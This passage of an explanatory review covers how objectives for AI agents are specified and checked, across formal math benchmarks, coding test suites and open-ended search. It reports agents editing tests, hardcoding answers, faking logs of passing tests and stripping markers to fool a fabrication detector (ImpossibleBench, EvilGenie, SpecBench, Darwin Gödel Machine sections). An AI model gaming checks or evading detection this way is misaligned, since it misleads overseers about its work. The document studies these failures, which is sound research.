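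Without these conditions, some cases are trivial. If *k* is 3, no prime may divide *f*(*n*), so *f*(*n*) must be 1 or −1, which happens only finitely often. If *k* is 5 and every value of *f* is a multiple of 8, no value can be cube-free. An expert would exclude such cases without mentioning them, but a prover could legitimately use them.

### Testing the statement

Formal Conjectures has two main defenses besides human review. The first is that anyone who introduces a new definition should also prove small facts that ought to follow from it. Trying to prove that *x* + 1 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of odd coefficients, because the proof would have failed. Such tests and other basic facts about definitions make up 36% of the collection.

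The maintainers also regularly run automated provers, including DeepMind's AlphaProof, to try to prove and refute the statements. When a prover succeeds, the result usually exposes a mistake in how the statement was formalized. This is much like scoring a useless solution before a run, except that the prover also finds the solution.

A prover detects only errors that make a statement easy enough to prove or disprove. When the maintainers audited a sample of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple tests, they found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Three were weaker than intended and four were impossible to prove. The other seven had a slightly different meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, so running a prover on them would be of little help in judging whether they were faithful.

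Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, which creates another loophole. An agent asked for the smallest number with some property could reply "the smallest number with that property" and prove it in one line. Lean can confirm that the answer is correct, but a person or another AI system has to judge whether it is informative.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, used AI agents to review the statements themselves. Their benchmark, assembled in October 2026, contains 200 research problems in Lean, of which 110 had been solved that year and 90 were still open. For each problem, one agent compared the statement with its source clause by clause, and another looked for loopholes by trying to find an easy proof or refutation. After at most two rounds of repairs, both reviewers passed 139 statements outright and had only minor objections to the other 61.

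Because AI agents did all the reviewing, these verdicts don't show how many errors both reviewers missed. Proofs or recomputed certificates that fitted the new statements provide some independent support for 50 of the solved problems. If Lean accepts a proof of an open problem, Yao and colleagues suspend the problem and review its statement first, because they consider an error in the statement more likely than a discovery.

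Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured how well earlier models found faults in a set of 92 problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labeled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Such a model is useful for deciding what people should read, but requiring a repair for every warning would waste much of their time.

Bad statements can make an agent's score too low or too high. Two provers had solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible average doesn't show that the statements are sound. Formal specifications of software have the same weakness.

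### A target that others wrote first

If the people who want a result also write the formal statement, they may choose a convenient version without noticing. Using a statement that someone else wrote earlier prevents this. Quanta Magazine reports that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The result is that solutions can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling this problem.

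Clay's official wording lists four alternatives, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. OpenAI proved two, both of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Its Lean proof targeted the statement that Formal Conjectures had already published, with changes only to technical details such as imports and notation. OpenAI therefore did not set its own success criterion, and anyone can compare the two versions. Lean proofs of two other results from 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem, also used statements already in Formal Conjectures.

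A problem stated in advance can still differ from what most people had in mind. Scientific American explains that experts usually wrote the Navier–Stokes problem without the force because they assumed it wouldn't affect whether a solution blows up. OpenAI's proof depends on the force, so it doesn't determine whether a solution can blow up without it. But the official problem included the force from the start, and OpenAI answered that problem.

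In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) have a narrower complaint, which is that the Lean check shouldn't be treated as evidence for the written proof that OpenAI also published. The Lean proof doesn't always follow the written one. One estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in Lean requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, both the estimate and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has shown the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

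Their paper gives a simpler example of the problem. They gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked for a Lean version of their argument, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct roots.

That response succeeds if the objective is to prove the statement and fails if the objective is to check the argument, but Lean accepts the code in both cases. Mathematicians who want to learn a method from OpenAI's written proof still need someone to read it.

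### Scoring a construction

Many mathematical questions ask for a good example, such as a tighter packing of circles, and an agent can search for one by maximizing a score. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs, an evaluator scores what each program finds, and the system builds on the better ones.

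One problem asks whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, out of 21. But this score stays the same whether two cylinders miss each other by a mile or by a hair, so it gives the search little direction. Georgiev and colleagues instead used the distance between the cylinders' axes, which is exactly 2 when two cylinders touch. AlphaEvolve had to minimize

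$$\text{loss} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (2 - \text{distance between axes})^2$$

A pair whose axes are 2.1 apart contributes 0.01, and one at 2.01 contributes 0.0001, so every small step toward a distance of 2 improves the score. Georgiev and colleagues report that the continuous score made the search faster and more successful. Within two hours, AlphaEvolve reduced the loss for seven cylinders to about 10⁻²³.

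A tiny loss does not prove that an exact solution exists. Other mathematicians had already proved that one exists for seven cylinders, after months of computation. For eight, AlphaEvolve could not get the loss below 0.003, which suggests but doesn't prove that no exact solution exists.

A near-perfect score does not always mean that a perfect one is possible. In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to place $2^{k-2}+1$ points so that no *k* of them formed a convex polygon, and its loss was the number of such polygons. For every *k* up to 8, it got the count down to one. Mathematicians had already proved that zero is impossible for *k* up to 6, so one was the best possible result in those cases.

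AlphaEvolve also exploited weak evaluators. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test only finitely many points, so a function can pass the test and still be negative between them. In the cylinder problem, nearly parallel cylinders could have passed because of rounding errors, so the evaluator required all contacts to lie within a bounded cube.

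Some repairs narrow the question. In a problem about how many points can lie on how many lines, ordinary computer arithmetic can't determine whether a point lies exactly on a line. Georgiev and colleagues therefore restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts. This made the test exact but excluded arrangements that can't be drawn on such a grid.

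Telling AlphaEvolve what was achievable also helped. In a search for small Nikodym sets, it initially found only sets much larger than the smallest known. When the researchers reran the search and mentioned the smallest known size, without explaining how to reach it, AlphaEvolve improved immediately and eventually matched that size to leading order. Giving an agent a target that someone has already reached can therefore help, although an open problem may not have one.

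The AlphaEvolve researchers usually spent up to a few hours writing the evaluator and preparing each problem. An agent that works from stated problems needs less preparation. Aletheia went through all 700 Erdős problems in about a week, and Yao and colleagues have gathered 12,151 records of research problems from 62 sources. But only 16% of those records include a Lean statement. For the rest, someone would have to write and verify one before Lean could be used to check a proof.

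## Test suites and written specifications as objectives for coding agents

Programmers usually check their software with a test suite and rarely prove it correct. Each test runs the code on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. A coding agent can run the suite after every change and see which tests fail, so the suite is a convenient objective. But the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong on others.

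Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the objective is to pass three tests:

- [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3].
- [5, 4] becomes [4, 5].
- An empty list stays empty.

A lookup table with these three answers passes without sorting anything. A *property test* catches this by checking a rule on many inputs. Here the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the test generates 1,000 random lists, the table lacks answers for nearly all of them.

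A formal specification states the rule mathematically, so that a proof can cover every possible list. But the person writing it might remember only the order:

$$\text{out}_1 \le \text{out}_2 \le \dots \le \text{out}_n$$

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in order, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A proof that the function meets this specification would be valid, just as a proof of a misformalized theorem can be.

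| Function | Three tests | Property test | Specification of order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Looks up the three answers, otherwise returns the list unchanged | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Always returns an empty list | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Sorts but drops repeated numbers | Passes | Fails, if the random lists contain repeats | Passes |

Testing a specification on outputs known to be correct or incorrect is an easy way to find gaps in it. For the input [3, 1, 2], a specification for sorting in ascending order should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [3, 2, 1], [1, 1, 3] and the empty list. This check is especially useful when a language model writes both the specification and the code, since the same misunderstanding could affect both.

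Even the full rule for sorting leaves out speed. A function that tries orderings until it finds a sorted one satisfies the rule, but it may have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings to sort 20 different numbers. Tests can also be too strict. If the function sorts customers by age, two customers of the same age may come in either order, and a test that expects one order rejects correct programs that produce the other.

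### SWE-bench

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives agents objectives based on issues (bug reports or requests) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. For each task, the agent receives the text of one issue and the code as it was before the fix, and must change the code so that two sets of hidden tests pass. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and are included to catch damage to existing features.

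The developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix, often after a discussion that the agent can't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the scikit-learn library, where a user reported that the code ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with exact wording, but the issue doesn't ask for a warning or give the wording.

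OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. These figures are probably too high, because OpenAI counted a problem if even one reviewer rated it severe. It discarded 68.3% of the tasks and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. Its scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing hard tasks doesn't explain the whole increase.

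Flaws remained after the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular fix. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the issue, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. In one of these, the original fix had resolved three issues, but the agent saw only one.

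OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may contain more. The 16.4% is already well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated.

The audit also found that models had learned some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them depended on an unstated parameter named `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A vague issue combined with a strict test therefore gives an advantage to models that saw the answer in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

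OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter had picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed every broken task could score no higher than about 70%, so the best models must pass many of them. Some of those tasks have tests that are too weak, and in others a model can presumably guess or remember the missing detail.

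### Tests that are too strict and too weak

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for overly strict tests without costly expert review. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every correct fix a competent developer might write from the task description would pass the tests. They flagged a task as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public Pro tasks.

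The 30 best submissions to Verified solved only 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. To see whether the tests were at fault, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen them, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions, and 61% passed. Some of those solutions may be wrong, since looser tests accept more solutions whether or not the original tests were too strict. When the researchers made Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed. The large difference between 61% and 29% still supports the claim that strict tests reject many correct fixes.

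Weak tests can accept wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) generated plausible but wrong solutions to tasks in SWE-bench Verified and added tests that reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Strengthening weak tests can make them too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* researchers found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to the behavior of the original fix, and had to revise or remove them. Weak tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so the two errors partly cancel, as they can in mathematical benchmarks. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that loosening the strict tests would raise the top submissions' scores by up to 12 percentage points, while strengthening the weak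 ones lowered the leader's score by 16.6 points.

Some requirements are hard to test. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The Decoder reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR doesn't consider the result a fundamental limit on the agents' ability, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

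### When the tests contradict the instructions

An agent that encounters a faulty test can report it, follow the instructions and fail, or find some way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) forces this choice by altering tests so that no correct program can pass. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have equally many odd and even digits. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires three.

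The researchers told the agents to follow the written specification and not to modify the tests, so every pass indicated cheating. They tested eight models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test answer had been altered, and 2.9% of short contest problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. When the SWE-bench tests contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the time.

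Claude models mostly edited the tests despite the instruction. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some returned a special object that counts as equal to anything, and others counted how often the test had called a function so they could return different outputs for the same input.

Several changes reduced the cheating:

- **Clearer instructions.** On contest problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut its rate from 92% to 1%. For o3, the same instructions cut it from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, strict instructions helped less, with GPT-5 falling from 66% to 54%.
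- **A way out.** When agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate on SWE-bench fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Less access.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores, but it stopped only the agents that edited tests.

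The loosest instructions told agents to follow the specification and pass every test, which was impossible. An agent that satisfied the tests instead of the specification was arguably resolving a contradiction in its objective. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions mentioned only the specification and the ban on editing tests. They apparently treated passing the tests as the goal.

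Real test suites contain contradictions by accident. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder that also contained the tests and the script that runs them. In nine of the problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded answers in four of these nine, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 in three, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in two. On the 145 sound problems, they hardcoded answers in one, three and zero, respectively.

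Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the contrast is large. In some of the faulty problems, the expected answer is arbitrary, so an agent can pass practically only by hardcoding it or changing the tests. Repairing a test can therefore remove the agent's reason to cheat as well as its opportunity.

Claude Code also gave partial solutions to 20.7% of the sound problems. For example, it might solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues don't count these partial solutions as reward hacking. Three of the partial solutions passed the held-out tests, which were a random sample of the original tests and so had the same weaknesses. A language model that read the code was a better detector than the held-out tests. A May 2026 version of the study included newer models. Hacking declined across Anthropic's successive reasoning models,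 but the researchers found no clear trend overall. They caution that newer models may still hack on problems harder than the ones in the study.

### Passing every test without building the system

Held-out tests are more informative when they differ in kind from the visible ones. In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, agents build 30 complete systems, from a parser that takes about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel that takes 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features as a real user would. Agents also receive a full written specification that covers these combinations. The score is the difference between the two pass rates:

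$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

Agents running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large. For Claude Code it was roughly 43 to 48 points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in system size. The largest gap was 21 points for systems of under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those of more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

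One agent, asked to write a compiler, wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible test programs and their outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table because it compared only scores on the visible tests.

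Such exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote pieces that worked alone but not together. One database could join tables and group rows, but it couldn't group by a column from a joined table. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call every gap between visible and held-out results reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent can fail the harder tests simply because it can't build the system. They acknowledge that failures like the database's are not deliberate.

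Zhao and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding combined tests to the visible suite, and the results support this distinction. The gap for one database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do better but had lacked the feedback. The gap for the compiler rose by 25 points, which they attribute to conflicting demands on tightly connected code.

They also report an earlier study in which agents reviewed their own work for reward hacking. A review after each improvement reduced the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on a benchmark of small programs for graphics processors, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a benchmark of ten algorithm problems. The second benchmark is small, but the result gives no reason to rely on self-review.

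Agents often write their own tests, and these inherit the agents' misunderstandings. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, which completed 95% of programming requests taken one at a time but only 51% when 20 requests built on one another. The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, and the next request was about twice as likely to fail if those tests had missed a mistake. When asked whether an implementation was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time. A single outside message that the work was wrong, followed by one repair attempt, raised completion of the linked requests from 51% to 59%.

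### A C compiler built from existing tests

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who also worked on ImpossibleBench, reported a much larger project that relied on outside tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

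Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. The checker has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Carlini collected high-quality test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this.

The Linux kernel caused a different problem because it is one huge test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled, so each agent could work on different files. Unlike a test suite, which covers only the programs it contains, a trusted compiler can supply a comparison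 for any C program, but few new projects have such a reference.

The compiler still had weaknesses. The code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC with all of GCC's optimizations off. It also relies on GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version was too large. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems without full success, so better tests alone probably would not have fixed them. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, compared the result to a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

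Zhao and colleagues later ran the compiler on their own tests. It passed 97.8% of the single-feature tests but 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, mainly because it accepts invalid programs. For instance, it compiles a call that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The project's main test suite checks that valid programs run correctly, but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones.

They say the compiler is 186,000 lines long and that a person supervised the project continuously, while Carlini reports 100,000 lines and no active human intervention. They may have tested a later version, since Carlini planned to let Claude continue, but that wouldn't explain the disagreement about supervision.

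### Written specifications

Many developers now try to prevent such gaps by describing the software more fully before an agent writes any code. In *specification-driven development*, the developer and the agent first write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, which guide the work. Tools such as Spec Kit and Kiro provide templates for these documents.

The wording of a specification can change what an agent does. One developer interviewed for *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) works on a team that writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. The framework lists 40 practices for making expectations and decisions explicit.

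Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, analyzed Reddit discussions and examined 266 active repositories. They found that implementation details may help an agent but also make a specification go out of date sooner. If a specification names the file that contains a function and someone later moves the function, the next agent to read the specification starts with the wrong location. The practitioners mostly described checking the specification against the code when they finished a change, not as the software evolved afterwards.

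Agarwal and colleagues note that evidence about the method comes largely from companies that sell the tools, and eight of their interviewees make such tools. Interviews and repositories show how people use specifications, but not whether the resulting software is better. To find out, researchers would need to have agents do the same tasks with and without a written specification, then score the software with tests that neither group of agents has seen.

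Specifications also need revision. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a study in which an agent's specification went through 14 rounds of refinement against the code. Specifying everything in advance may therefore be as unrealistic here as it was for Simon's architect.

### Asking before building

An agent that can't find a requirement in the text could ask about it. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) contains 163 tasks from real projects, with an average of 4.5 requirements per task that the implementation depends on but the issue leaves implicit. Some of these are probably obvious from the existing code, so an agent that asked about all of them would be tiresome to work with. More often, though, agents guess instead of asking. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* cites evidence that they struggle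 to recognize when information is missing, even when asking would improve the result.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) gives a coding agent an incomplete request for new software and lets it question a simulated client. One score measures how well the agent understands the requirements after questioning, and the other is the share of 100 tasks in which its software passes every acceptance test. Together, the scores can distinguish an agent that misunderstood the client from one that understood but wrote faulty code.

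Judging the questions is harder. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses 500 issues with information removed, and counts a question as answerable if the complete issue contains the answer. This is easy to score, but it gives no credit for questions about things the original issue never settled, which may be the most useful ones.

In a company, the requirements for a task may be spread among many people. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026 that places agents in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments has 26 simulated colleagues, who hold different and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

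The difference between these figures is less serious than it looks, because an agent that met each of six independent requirements 63% of the time would meet all six only 6% of the time. The low completion rate shows that a test pass rate indicates little about whether someone could use the finished work, but it doesn't by itself show that agents failed to ask the right colleagues.

### Combining tests and prose

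An agent can easily run a test suite thousands of times and get a definite result each time, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. A written specification such as "reject every program that the C standard forbids" also covers cases that nobody listed, but an agent can't run it as a check, and two competent developers may interpret a vaguer specification differently.

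Most mismatches between tests and specifications seem to arise when people write the two separately. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined tests that depend on a name or file location that the specification never gives and an agent couldn't infer. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger changes, 25 of 98 graded milestones had at least one such test. Parts of the software with this problem failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without it. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely unchanged, so the problem affected their scores more than their ranking.

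Ding then checked four other benchmarks. The problem affected at least a third of the tasks where the descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries, but almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* instead uses an AI agent that writes tests to fit each submitted solution. The instructions can therefore read like an ordinary message from a colleague, with no list of required function names. But the scoring depends on how the testing agent interprets that message, and the agent may write different tests for different solutions.

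For a function that sorts customers by age, the person assigning the work could combine the two forms as follows:

- **Description:** Return every customer exactly once, youngest first. Customers of the same age may appear in any order. A list of a million customers must take less than ten seconds.
- **Visible tests:** A few short lists, including an empty one and one with repeated ages. The agent can run these but not edit them.
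- **Held-out tests:** Random lists of many lengths, checked for order and for missing or repeated customers, and one list of a million customers to check the time.
- **Conflicts:** The description takes priority. If a test contradicts it, stop and report the test.

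## Fixed objectives versus open-ended search in discovery

A sorting function is easy to specify because everyone knows what a sorted list looks like. For a more ambitious goal, such as curing a disease that nobody understands, researchers may be able to recognize a cure but not tell whether they are getting closer to one. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that an objective can do more harm than good in such cases. An agent that keeps only the steps that bring it visibly closer to the goal may discard steps it needs to get there.

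Lehman and Stanley call the steps that eventually lead to a goal *stepping stones*. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to trap them further. They call a measure deceptive if it points the search in the wrong direction. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that measuring closeness to a goal becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to culture, pointing out that jazz and blues led to rock and roll although nobody was aiming for it.

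In a maze, a robot guided by its distance to the exit can end up in a dead end next to the exit, even if the distance is measured accurately and nobody games it. This problem is different from Goodhart's law.

### Picbreeder

Stanley's best-known example is Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors a set of computer-generated images and produced variations on the ones they liked and picked. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. Starting from abstract shapes, they eventually bred recognizable images, including a skull.

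When an algorithm tried to breed a target image by selecting pictures that resembled it, the typical results after 30,000 generations were what Stanley calls "terrible". The ancestors of the skull did not look like a skull, and visitors had chosen them because they were interesting for other reasons. Stanley argues that the algorithm would have done even worse with a better program for comparing images, presumably because it would have rejected those ancestors more reliably.

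The comparison is somewhat unfair to the algorithm. It had to produce one particular image, while the visitors only had to produce something they liked. If the visitors started over, they would probably breed other good pictures but not a skull. A fairer test would set the same goal for both methods in advance.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley ran such a test with *novelty search*, which rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works as follows:

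1. Run each candidate and record a short description of its behavior, such as where a robot ended up.
2. Compare that description with those of the current candidates and of an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Compute the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from the most similar behaviors.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
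5. Create the next generation by varying the most novel candidates.

The novelty of a candidate *x* is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest behaviors. Suppose *k* is 3. A robot whose nearest neighbors are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 has a novelty of 2, while one whose nearest neighbors are at 20, 25 and 30 has a novelty of 25.

In the experiment, small neural networks steered a simulated robot through a maze within a fixed time. One version of the search rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, another rewarded them for ending somewhere new, and a third gave them random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

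| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as rewarding closeness to the exit, averaging 18,274 compared with 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than assigning random scores, because the robots gathered in dead ends near the exit. (A later passage in the paper gives four successes for rewarding closeness in the hard maze.)

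Novelty search still used the goal to judge success, by checking whether each robot had reached the exit, but no longer used it to guide selection. Lehman and Stanley also described each robot by its final position, which is the one aspect of its behavior that matters for reaching an exit. When they described robots by their distance from the exit alone, so that robots in opposite corners could count as identical, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Choosing what counts as different therefore takes some knowledge of the problem, but the description can be coarse. Novelty search still worked when they divided the maze into four squares and recorded only each robot's final square.

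The open maze shows how novelty search can fail. With two outer walls gone, a robot could leave in a slightly different direction each time and always end somewhere new, without learning anything about the maze.

### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods combine a score with a search for variety. One of the best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The researcher chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm varies a solution from the grid and measures the new solution's features to find its cell. It keeps the new solution if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one.

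Suppose an engineer wants a fast walking robot and sorts designs into a grid by ten weight ranges and five leg counts. Each of the 50 cells holds the fastest design of its kind. A slow, heavy, four-legged robot stays in the grid as long as it is the fastest four-legged design in its weight range, and a variation on it may later turn out to be the fastest robot of all. A search that kept only the fastest design overall would have discarded the slow robot.

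The grid protects only those stepping stones that differ in the chosen features. It also doesn't fix a badly chosen score. If the engineer measures speed over the first two seconds, some cells may fill up with robots that fall forward.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied an archive to coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark instead.

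It starts with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance. The underlying language model stays the same, so all the improvement comes from changes to the agent's tools and ways of working.

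After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested versions without some of the parts:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% |
| Agents improve, but the original agent writes every change | 39.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% |

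The paper presents the last row as the system without open-ended exploration. That version is a weak baseline because it keeps bad changes and builds on them. A research agent pursuing a fixed objective usually works more like the version that always builds on the best agent. Compared with that version, the archive added about 10 points rather than 27. Even the 10-point gain is uncertain, because the researchers scored the best agents on at most 200 tasks, so each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points or more. The best agent's ancestry does support the stepping-stone argument, because it includes two agents that scored worse than their parents.

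The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed objective, the benchmark score, and agents can game it like any other. Sakana AI helped develop the system, and its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of passing tests without running any. The researchers then ran a separate search for agents that would not make up tool calls. Real tool calls left special markers in the log, and a hidden program detected fake ones by looking for copies of those markers in the model's own text.

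After two rounds of changes, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which the instructions forbade. Another reached 1.67 out of 2 without gaming the score. The researchers found the exploit because the archive records every change to the code. They also report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the detection program.

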